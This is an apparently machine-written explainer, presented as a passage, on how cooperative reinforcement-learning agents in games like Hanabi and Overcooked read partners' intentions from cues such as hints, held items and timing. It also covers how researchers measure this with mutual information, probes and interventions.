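# How learned agents read partners' intentions from incidental cues during coordination

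## What counts as reading a partner's intention from a cue?

Cooperative artificial agents are programs that share a task with other programs or people and succeed or fail together with them. Many learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The right move for one partner usually depends on what the other is about to do, so each agent has to predict the other. Often there is no channel for announcing plans, and the agent has only its partner's visible behaviour to go on: where the partner goes, what it carries, which of several permitted moves it picks, and how long it waits.

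A person and a program are cooking together in a kitchen. One pot of soup is done and another still needs an onion. The person, who is standing next to the plates, picks one up. The program can at least infer that the person now holds a plate. It can very probably also infer that the person is about to serve the soup, since a plate has few other uses in that kitchen. If the two had practised together for weeks, it might infer something much more specific, such as that adding the onion is now its job.

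*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly this scene, but in its version the program wrongly predicts what the person will do. The layout favours having the person add the onion and the program serve. A program that assumes optimal play therefore predicts that the person will turn round for an onion, although an onlooker would guess from where the person is standing that they are going for a plate. The program keeps walking towards its own plate dispenser, and both cooks end up going for the same soup.

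An agent reads a partner's intention from a cue when it acts differently because the cue predicts what the partner will do or what the partner needs done. For a learned partner, "intention" is shorthand for the actions its training has disposed it to take, or for the response it has come to rely on, and does not imply an inner life.

### What each agent sees, and what both want

An agent's policy π is the rule it uses to choose its next action from its action-observation history τ, the record of everything it has seen and done so far. The probability that it picks action a after that history is π(a | τ). In the tasks discussed here, the agents receive the same reward, so neither has a motive to mislead the other, and both do better if their behaviour is easy to interpret.

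The standard formal model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts only on its own history. "Partially observable" means that agents may not see the whole state of the world. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' present actions. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that an agent in a partially observable world must remember what it can no longer see, and must also predict its partners if it has any. Doing this exactly requires a full probability distribution over the hidden state and the other agents' policies, which is computationally infeasible for all but tiny problems. Practical systems therefore often use recurrent neural networks, which compress the history into a running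 memory.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes games whose rules hide a fixed set of facts, such as the cards in a player's own hand, from kitchen tasks where the agent loses sight of a partner who walks out of view. In the kitchen tasks, the agent has to infer the partner's location and next subtask. The partner's plan stays hidden even when the agent can see the whole kitchen.

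In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues point out that the distribution over hidden states after a given history depends on which policy produced the earlier moves. Two agents who assume different policies can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same partner's move without either making a mistake in reasoning. This causes much of the difficulty in coordinating with unfamiliar partners.

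### Training partners and strangers

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it trained with. It is the usual way to train a cooperative team, and it maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected total reward when the first agent follows π₁ and the second π₂. But many tasks have several equally good pairs of policies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Either side works if both robots use it. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

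Cross-play tests agents from separate training runs together. If the two roles in a game differ, the cross-play score averages over both ways of assigning them. Researchers then compare it with the self-play score, and a large gap suggests that the agents learned something only their training partners understand. Poor training, or unfamiliarity with the situations a new partner creates, can also cause a gap. Most published figures come from inter-seed cross-play, in which the runs use the same algorithm and implementation and differ only in the random seed, as Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) note in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*. This is about the mildest test of coordination with unfamiliar partners, because agents built independently by two laboratories would differ in much more than the seed.

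Two research problems concern agents that have never met, and people often confuse them. One, zero-shot coordination, is to design training methods whose independently produced agents cooperate at first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with the example of several firms building self-driving cars that will meet in traffic. The firms cannot agree on the cars' behaviour beforehand, but they can agree on a learning rule, and the problem is which rule to choose.

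Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that cooperates with unknown teammates it does not control. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed it as a challenge to the field. They proposed evaluating a candidate agent by substituting it for a random member of a working team and measuring the team's performance over many such trials. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list the assumptions as no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and a common objective, though teammates may also have other aims that do not conflict with it.

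A toy game shows how much the two problems can differ. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, and the levers have no labels that the players could agree on. Self-play pairs settle on one of the nine, which varies between runs. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an ad hoc agent facing a population of such players can do no better than choose among the nine at random, for an expected score of about 0.11. Designers in the zero-shot problem can do far better, since every pair of strangers scores 0.9 if everyone's method leads to the one lever that stands out. Neither strategy suits the other problem, and an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever would score nothing with partners who learned by self-play.

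Sources disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. In the 2020 other-play paper, by contrast, an ad hoc agent typically learns about its teammates during play, often by inferring which of several known types they belong to, whereas a zero-shot agent arrives with a fixed policy and meets only partners that were also designed to play with strangers. This second distinction is more useful for studying how agents read cues. An ad hoc agent must cope with whatever habits its teammates have, so it has good reason to learn to read them, while a designer working on zero-shot coordination can try to produce agents with no private habits that need reading.

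### The games

Much of the evidence comes from two games, and their rules matter in detail.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who all play on the same side. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for artificial intelligence. Every player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour contains three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. Hands hold five cards with two or three players and four cards with more. On each turn a player does one of three things:

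- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. At least one card must match, so a hint is always true. It costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it comes next in its colour's stack, it stays there. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

A player who plays or discards a card draws a replacement, and completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when the players complete all the stacks, when they lose their third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. The score is one point per card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, losing all three lives gives a score of zero, though much research counts the cards played up to that point.

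Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content, which is what the rules alone establish, whoever gave the hint. If a teammate points at a single card and says "red", the literal content is that this card is red and the others are not. Because tokens are scarce, the player can also infer that the teammate used one on that card now because it is probably playable. Bard and colleagues distinguish what an action does from "why it happened", and they note that even people new to the game reason in this way.

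In the research version of Overcooked by Carroll and colleagues, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup onto a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. A cook has six actions: moving in four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Both cooks see everything, and neither has an action meant for sending messages. Five layouts recur in the literature. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, they must travel between opposite corners without blocking one another. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can finish a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, it is more efficient to pass onions across the counter than to carry them round.

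Three other benchmarks come up often. OvercookedV2 (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) limits how far each cook can see, picks the recipe at random and shows it only to cooks near an indicator. In Level-Based Foraging, as *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, agents on a grid collect a food item only if the levels of the agents loading it together add up to at least the item's level. In Yōkai, players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. Unlike a Hanabi hint, this hint need not be true.

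### Grounded cues and conventions

An incidental cue is anything observable about a partner or the scene that helps predict the partner but is not a message under the task's rules. This is a working definition, not an established term; papers mostly use the terms "conventions" and "grounded information", and sometimes "implicit communication". The definition covers a carried plate, a position near a pot, and a partner's timing. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) tested 150 people and several AI models, and found that a strategy of inferring the partner's belief from the partner's timing best described how both people and frontier models behaved. Hanabi hints are a borderline case, because a hint's literal content is a message, but the choice of that hint over the others available is an incidental cue.

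Incidental cues differ in where their meaning comes from. The meaning of a grounded cue follows from how the task works, so it holds for any competent partner. A convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and only partners who follow the convention share that meaning. The 2021 off-belief paper gives an example from Hanabi. When a partner points out a green card, the card's colour is grounded information. If the two players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, then "green" also means "playable", but only between those two. Carroll and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents had come to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to say that the partner's *newest* card was playable, a meaning no person would guess.

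Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game that includes both sorts of signal. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. Bob must say which it is, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall that blocks Bob's view of the animal, which leaves them with a certain 5. Either player can also quit for a small reward. The light can tell Bob which animal it is only if both players know which one "on" stands for. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light instead of removing the wall. It wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but chose "on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought "on" more naturally meant dog.

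The word "grounded" needs some care, because the literature often uses it more narrowly. For Gessler and colleagues, grounded communication gives verifiable information "independent of the actor's intentions". The off-belief paper makes this exact with its grounded belief, which weighs each possible course of events by how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the agent's observations, and ignores how likely the partner was to act as it did:

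grounded belief in τ ∝ P(τ) × P(observations | τ)

Here τ stands for the full course of events, including the hidden parts. On this strict reading, the plate in the kitchen shows only that the partner holds a plate, not what the partner will do next. The wider definition used here also allows inferences about the partner's purpose, as long as they rest on the task rather than on one partner's habits. The two definitions give different results for the Demo Cook layouts of OvercookedV2, where one cook knows the recipe and can reveal it only by the ingredients it puts in the pot. Gessler and colleagues class these layouts as having no grounded communication. Under the wider definition, however, an onion in the pot is a grounded cue, because it points to an onion recipe for anyone who knows how the kitchen works and assumes the other cook is competent.

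*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rule-dependent from convention-dependent behaviour. It follows the philosopher David Lewis (1969) in treating a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. When a task leaves only one good action, all sensible partners take it, but when several are equally good, each pair needs a way to choose between them, and that is its convention. This suggests that if many different partners do the same thing in the same situation, the task is probably the reason, and the next partner will probably do it too.

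The test is only as reliable as its sample of partners. Someone who has driven only in the United States, where everyone keeps to the right, might think drivers everywhere do the same. "Off-Belief Learning" also notes that not all conventions come from ties between interchangeable options.

The same kind of action can also fall on either side of this distinction. In a block-placing game that the Stanford AI Lab uses to explain the same research, only Bob sees the target pattern, and he and Alice each place a block of their own colour. On his first turn, Bob puts his red block level with the spot where Alice's blue block belongs, but on the opposite side, a signal they worked out over many games. On his next turn, he moves the red block to where the pattern requires it. Anyone who knows the goal of the game could make sense of the second placement, but a new partner in Alice's role wouldn't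 understand the first.

### The same cue from two partners

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the distinction precise. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a Hanabi player receives a red hint on a card and wonders whether the partner wants it played or discarded. Before the hint the two are equally likely. Then

P(play | red) = P(red | play) / [P(red | play) + P(red | discard)]

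because the even prior odds cancel out. Imagine two training runs of one algorithm. In run A, partners send the red hint with probability 0.9 when they want the card played and 0.1 when they want it discarded. In run B the habit happens to have come out the other way round. For the kitchen, suppose that soup is ready and that the partner is equally likely to be about to serve it or to do something else. A partner from run A who means to serve picks up a plate with probability 0.9, and one who does not still does so with probability 0.2. In run B the figures are 0.8 and 0.2.

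| Cue and reading | Run | Probability of the cue if the reading is right | Probability of the cue if it is wrong | Belief in the reading after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red hint means "play" | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Red hint means "play" | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Plate means "about to serve" | A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Plate means "about to serve" | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

After a red hint, an agent from run A that meets a partner from run B will be 90% sure that it should play the card, when the right figure is 10%. Its estimate from the plate will be off by only two percentage points, so the plate is still a useful cue with the new partner, unlike the hint. Within run A, though, the hint was the better cue, so an agent that trains only with partners from its own run has no reason to trust it less than the plate.

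If the agent knows that its partner may be a stranger and thinks the two runs equally likely, it should average the probabilities over the runs. A red hint then has probability 0.5 whether the partner wants the card played or discarded, so the agent's belief stays at 0.5. The plate still gives a belief of about 0.81, so uncertainty about who the partner is makes the convention uninformative but has little effect on the grounded cue.

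A grounded reading can still be wrong. The plate figures are for a kitchen where soup is ready. With nothing cooked, a partner might pick up a plate early or just to clear a counter, so the plate would be weaker evidence that they mean to serve. The agent's prior expectations also matter. The program in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen assumed that its partner would play optimally, which meant fetching an onion. If that assumption is expressed as a prior probability of 0.02 that the person means to serve, then seeing the plate raises the probability only to about 0.08, even with run A's sound figures, and the program carries on towards its own plates.

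## How can one tell whether an agent reads its partner at all?

The kitchen program can have the person's plate in view and still ignore it. A good team score doesn't prove that an agent reads its partner either. Two cooks that trained together may each follow a fixed routine that happens to fit the other's, and they will keep delivering soups although neither responds to the other. A researcher therefore has to examine how much the agent's actions vary with what it sees, what its network holds in memory, or what it does when someone changes the partner's behaviour.

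### Mutual information

The mutual information between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. For X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, where p(x, y) is how often two values occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs at all. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

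For the invented Hanabi players in run A, the mutual information between giving a red hint and wanting the card played is 0.53 bits. It is also 0.53 bits in run B, where the habit is reversed, because mutual information measures how strongly two things are associated, regardless of direction. When the games from both runs are pooled, it drops to zero. The mutual information between a plate and serving is 0.40 bits in run A and still 0.33 bits in the pooled games. A mutual information figure therefore applies only to the set of partners it was computed from, and a convention can look like strong communication or none at all, depending on whose games were averaged.

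To find out whether an agent reads anything, researchers measure the mutual information between its observation and its action, I(O; A). They also measure the mutual information between its action and the hidden state that serves as its recurrent network's memory, I(H; A). If both are near zero, the agent behaves much the same whatever it sees.

Tessera and colleagues used both measures in their 2025 paper, on a task they built for the purpose, the Prediction Game. On every step, each of four agents picks an action and guesses what the others will pick. The agents share one reward, which depends on how many guesses are right, and each sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. The researchers also trained "blind" agents whose networks received no observations, not even their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed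 policies.

| Agent | Score with its training partners | Score after fixed policies replace two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, sighted | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless, sighted | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

In a game about predicting others, agents that can't see anyone do almost as well as agents that can. Histograms of the trained agents' choices suggest that this is because the agents stick to particular patterns of action, which makes them easy to predict without looking. The sighted agents mostly relied on these patterns too, instead of watching their partners. Their mutual information scores, I(O; A) and I(H; A), were low against a possible maximum of 8, and sight gave them no measurable advantage once the fixed policies were introduced. The confidence intervals for all four kinds of agent overlap.

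A further experiment shows that these networks can learn to read a partner. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch alongside two partners that cycle through their actions. Each partner repeats one action for a set number of steps before moving on to the next, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, and starts each episode at a random point in the cycle. The agent can't know from training where a partner will start, so it has to watch. Recurrent agents learned to do this well, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed to predict the cycling partners. Both measures of mutual information rose substantially.

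The same paper looked at three established benchmarks. In two-player Hanabi, I(O; A) reached 69% of its maximum and I(H; A) 32%, so the agents were using what they saw. Yet memoryless agents scored about as well as recurrent ones, perhaps partly because every observation included the entire discard pile and left less to remember. In MABrax, where separate agents control the parts of one robot's body and try to move it forward, memoryless agents did better than recurrent ones, and on some robots even blind agents earned a fair amount of reward. Memory helped a great deal in SMAX, a combat game based on StarCraft, where I(O; A) was 22% of its maximum and I(H; A) 33%. The first figure is well below Hanabi's and the second is about level with it, although Tessera and colleagues describe both as well below.

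None of these numbers separates the partner from the rest of the scene. A Hanabi player whose actions depend heavily on its observations might be looking mainly at the stacks on the table. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, went some way towards fixing this with conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is what X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. The version closest to reading a partner measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the other agent's own past already predicts:

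(1/T) Σ I(τⁱ up to t−1; Aʲ at t | τʲ up to t−1)

Here i and j are the two agents, and the sum runs over the T steps of an episode. Tessera and colleagues applied this and several related measures to 37 scenarios. They detected influence of one agent's past on another's actions in 30 of them, including Hanabi and all 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, but in only two of the five original Overcooked layouts. In all five original layouts, though, the cooks' simultaneous actions were more correlated than their current observations could explain. The researchers take this as a sign of rigid habits about who stands where, which would fit a kitchen where everything is visible and a routine is enough.

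These counts are less reliable than they look. The estimates can come out above zero even for unrelated quantities, so the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recomputed every measure, and counted a result as real if it exceeded the average of the shuffled versions. Noise alone could often exceed that average, and a scenario passed if any agent did so under any of the tested training set-ups. A finding of no influence is therefore stronger evidence than a finding of influence. The comparison of scores is more reliable. Actions depended on history to some extent in all 37 scenarios, but memory significantly improved the score in only 16. Hanabi was again among those where it didn't help. In 2025 the team had treated this as a limitation of the game, whereas the 2026 paper attributes more of it to training algorithms that fail to exploit memory.

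One of the 2026 measures has a deeper problem. It estimates how much one agent's private record helps to predict another's action, beyond everything the other agent has itself seen and done. An agent that acts only on its own history can't respond to anything outside it, so the true value would be zero everywhere if the calculation used the full history. The estimates were positive in one of the five original Overcooked layouts and in nine of the eleven in OvercookedV2. That pattern matches the hidden recipes in the newer game, but a positive figure means that the summary of the history left something out or that the estimate was off.

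One cook's past actions can reliably predict the other's next move even if the second cook isn't reading the first. Suppose one cook drops the last onion into the pot and the other goes to get a plate. The second cook may have looked only at the pot. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture dependence and not causation, although elsewhere they describe a positive result as "genuine causal influence".

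### Probes

To probe an agent's network, a researcher records its internal state over many episodes, labels each recording with some fact about the partner, and trains a simple classifier to predict that fact from the recording. If the classifier works on recordings it wasn't trained on, the internal state contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this in Overcooked with partners of varying speed. They divided the cooking into two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and gave each partner a separate cooldown (the number of time steps between its actions) for each subtask. The cooldowns came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The agent never received these numbers, but it had one extra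 action that set which subtask the partner worked on at any moment. It could therefore benefit from finding out which subtask the partner did faster and assigning the partner to it.

The researchers compared four ways of training the agent:

- a recurrent network that met many partners and could direct them;
- a recurrent network that met only one partner;
- a recurrent network that met many partners but couldn't direct them;
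- a memoryless network.

The agent that met and directed many partners delivered more soup than the memoryless agent and the one trained with a single partner. It was also better at matching partners to the work they did fastest. At the start of an episode, a probe of its memory predicted the partner's speeds no better than a probe trained on random numbers, but accuracy rose as the two cooked together. Accuracy also rose for the other two recurrent agents, though less, and was lowest for the one that couldn't direct its partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent comes to model its partner when it can use that knowledge. Consistent with this, when they made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner.

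The result for the agent trained with one partner is hard to reconcile with this account. Its training gave it no reason to track differences in speed, yet the probe predicted partners' speeds better from its memory than from that of an agent trained with the whole range. The probe is probably picking up partly on how much has happened, since more has happened by step 100 in a kitchen with a fast partner. The random-number comparison can't rule this out, because random numbers contain no information about the kitchen. A probe trained on the raw observations from the same stretch of play would be a fairer test. The evidence also comes from few trained agents, since the researchers kept only the best of five training runs for each layout.

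Their partner-switching experiment gives stronger evidence that an agent reads its partner. They trained another agent in episodes where the partner's speeds sometimes changed partway through. Then they tested it in 600-step episodes that began with a partner quick at ingredients and slow at serving, and reversed these speeds at step 300. Soup production fell after the switch and then recovered. The agent had kept its partner mostly on ingredients before the switch and moved it mostly to serving afterwards. Its hidden states also drifted towards those from episodes where the partner had the reversed speeds throughout. The experiment shows that the agent changes its behaviour to suit a change in its partner, which a probe alone could not have shown.

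In these experiments, the agent learns how competent its partner is, not what its partner intends. It doesn't need to guess whether the partner means to fetch an onion or serve a soup, because it makes that choice for the partner. Speed is also a steady trait that an agent can estimate over hundreds of steps, whereas an intention may last for ten. Still, the agent judges competence from an incidental cue, which is how much the partner gets done and how quickly. That cue is grounded, since a slow server is slow whatever conventions the pair have.

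Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained blind agents, which couldn't see their partner or the rest of the kitchen. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and they ranged from reliable to completely random. Across five layouts and six new partners per layout, a blind recurrent agent trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a blind memoryless agent. The first agent's success with new partners might seem to conflict with the Prediction Game, where blind agents' performance collapses when their partners change.

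The word "blind" covers two different conditions. Blind agents in the Prediction Game receive no input, so they cannot respond to anything a new partner does. The blind cook still perceives its own square, the direction it is facing and whatever it is holding. If it takes a plate to the pot and comes away without soup, it gains some information about whoever was supposed to fill the pot. The blind agents in the Prediction Game also learned together and could settle into habits that suited one another, while the cook trained with partners whose behaviour was already fixed but differed from one episode to the next. When Tessera and colleagues gave their own blind agents partners of that sort, the agents failed, as one would expect a cook with no input to do.

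The soup counts are weaker evidence of partner modelling than Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest. An agent that has worked with many useless partners may learn to do all the work itself. It would then beat an agent that relies on one good partner, even though it had formed no view of its own partner. The memoryless agent's soup count of 1.08 may have little to do with partners, since an agent that sees one square and remembers nothing will struggle to make soup with anyone. Showing that the blind agent adapts would require evidence that it does more of the work with bad partners than with good ones.

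Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) also probed for intentions, in a simpler setting. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, they trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, then trained a linear classifier to predict from one agent's network activations where another would end up. The classifier was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and did better than one trained on the raw observations. The network had therefore made the other agent's destination more explicit than it was in the input. The predictions beat chance even on the first step, before any agent had moved, so they must rely partly on starting positions.

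This experiment also showed that decoding accuracy can be misleading when agents have fixed habits. Under the standard training method, the agents developed favourite landmarks, and in one run the third agent took landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes. A classifier can predict such an agent almost perfectly by giving the same answer every time. Matiisen and colleagues therefore took their decoding figures from agents whose order they had shuffled in every episode, which prevented fixed roles. The agents with favourites were the easiest to predict and among the worst at adapting. When its two partners always went to fixed landmarks, the third agent completed the task 78% of the time if its favourite was free, and at most 5% of the time if it wasn't.

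Some newer agents make a separate probe unnecessary because they learn to forecast the next state of the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes one for Overcooked. The researchers infer which move the agent predicts its partner will make by comparing the partner's current position with the partner's position in the forecast. This shows the agent's prediction more directly than a probe does, but it doesn't establish that the agent uses the forecast to choose its own moves.

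### Interventions

Information that a probe can decode may play no part in what the agent does. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the researcher trains the probe after the network has finished learning, so the probe's accuracy shows what information the network's state contains, but not what the network does with it. Even networks with random weights preserve a good deal of information about their input. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with language models trained on data in which a given linguistic feature was useless for the task. Probes recovered the feature about as well as they did from models trained on ordinary data. A cook's network might likewise encode what the partner is holding, because that is part of its input, but never use it to choose an action.

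To tell whether an agent reads its partner, one can change something and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a network's internal representation and measures the effect on the main task. With a partner, one can also change what the agent observes.

Early work on agents with a message channel showed how misleading it can be to assume that an agent reads its partner without checking. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguished positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where the messages change what the receiver does. The researchers trained pairs of agents on small games with random payoffs, in which each agent could send a free message before acting. The messages predicted the senders' next actions,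 as if the senders were announcing their plans. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training, so no agent could gain by signalling. In the smallest games, the relationship between message and action was about as strong, at 0.198 against 0.202.

The correlation between an agent's messages and its actions was a by-product of the design, because each network computed both from the same internal features. It largely vanished when the researchers used separate networks. Changing the message also had practically no effect on the receiver's action in 89% of the smallest games and in nearly all of the largest. Incidental cues can likewise be mistaken for evidence that an agent reads its partner, because the partner's habits can predict its plans very well even when the agent ignores them.

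Lowe and colleagues measured listening by trying every possible message, with everything else in the game held constant, and recording how the receiver's action probabilities shifted. Holding the rest constant matters because a message might make the receiver go left in half the games and right in the other half, depending on the payoffs. An average over all games would then show no effect, even though the receiver listens every time.

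Actions can take the place of messages in this test. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked how agent j's choice would differ if agent k had acted otherwise, and scored k's influence as

D[ p(aʲ | aᵏ, s) ‖ Σ p(aʲ | ã, s) p(ã | s) ]

The left term is what j is likely to do given k's real action, and the right term is the average over the actions ã that k might have taken in the same situation s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The researchers rewarded some agents for having influence. In a game about gathering apples, one of these agents learned to move only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent's action probabilities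 shifted. The other agents in that game wandered about while they waited for apples, so only this agent's movement was a sign of an apple. *MAGIC* (2026) extends the idea over several steps. During training, it compares teammates' predicted futures after an agent's real action with those after a substitute action that was possible in the same situation.

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, devised a version for agents that have finished training. Their Intended Cooperation Values need only the agents' policies and no record of reward. The method carries out the agents' chosen actions one at a time. After each one, it checks how the action probabilities of the agents still waiting have changed, and it averages the changes over different orders and over the whole episode. One score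 measures how much more decided the others become:

certainty = log(number of actions) − entropy of the policy

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so certainty is zero for an agent with no preference among them. Another score measures whether two agents would act alike if they swapped places.

Selmonaj and colleagues take their clearest example from a version of Level-Based Foraging in which all the agents must stand around the same apple and load it together. When one agent steps to the square below an apple, its teammates immediately become more certain of their next moves, and everyone's expected reward rises. The researchers explain that the step makes clear where the others should go. That is plausible, but the step also puts the agent nearer to this apple than to any other and fills a square that nobody else can then use. The teammates may have inferred which apple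 the agent is after, or they may just have fewer places left to stand.

Greater certainty isn't always a sign of cooperation either. In a game of tag, approaching pursuers made the prey more certain of what to do, presumably run away. Averages can also hide important moments. In simulated football, teammates had no noticeable average effect on the certainty of the player with the ball, but in one recorded match they made that player more certain just before a goal. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole state, so it is less accurate where an action may go unnoticed.

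To learn which cue an agent reads, a researcher has to change that cue and keep the rest of the scene the same. In the kitchen, the researcher could freeze the game just after the person picks up the plate, replace it with an onion, and compare the program's action probabilities in the two scenes. If the probabilities are identical, the plate made no difference at that moment. The researcher could then restore the plate and move the person across the room to see how their position affects the probabilities.

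Such edits can go wrong in several ways. Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking an input, because a network may fail on input unlike anything in its training, even if what was removed carried no information. Swapping in a value that really occurs, such as an onion for a plate, is safer, but the resulting combination may still be new to the agent, and a poor response to an unfamiliar scene is easily mistaken for a response to the cue. A recurrent agent may also remember the plate from a moment ago, so the edit has to cover the recent past. Cues can also be redundant. If the person's position already reveals the plan, changing the plate may have no effect in that scene, even though the agent would rely on the plate if the position were ambiguous.

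A successful swap shows that the agent responds to the cue, but not that it reads the cue correctly or that the same reading would work with other partners. For example, the Hanabi player from run A would respond strongly to a red hint from a run B partner but usually misread it. To tell a grounded cue from a convention, researchers have to repeat the test across separately trained agents. Hanabi suits this well because it has few enough moves that researchers can tabulate each agent's response to each one.

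Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, make a complete case that a single agent plans when it plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained probes to read from the agent's network, square by square, which way it would later push a box. Probes given only the raw board did far worse. By altering the network's internal representation of the plan, they could also steer the agent into carrying out a plan they had chosen. Work of this kind is still scarce for agents in teams. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in that field and warn that explanations drawn from trained networks can be illusory.

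Mon-Williams and colleagues propose extending their study by starting an agent with the memory left over from an earlier episode and testing whether it adapts faster to the same partner. A stricter variant would give it the memory of a different partner. If the agent then had a slow server serve the soup, and took a while to correct the mistake, its memory of the earlier partner would have to be guiding its choices.

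## What do Hanabi agents read into a hint beyond what it says?

A Hanabi team has too few hints to identify every card it needs, so it must play many cards on partial information and make few mistakes. Players can infer some of the missing information from their partner's choice of hint, because the partner could have given a different one.

Agents that read more into a hint play cards after fewer hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) counted the hints in games between the agents from "Off-Belief Learning", which come in five levels. Level 1 learns to interpret earlier moves as if a random player had made them, so it relies on little except a hint's literal content. Each higher level interprets moves as if the level below had made them. In 56% of plays by level-1 agents, at least two hints had already pointed at the card. At level 5, the figure is 38%, and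 most of the other plays follow a single hint. The average self-play score is 21.1 at level 1 and 24.2 at level 5.

### Tables of hints and responses

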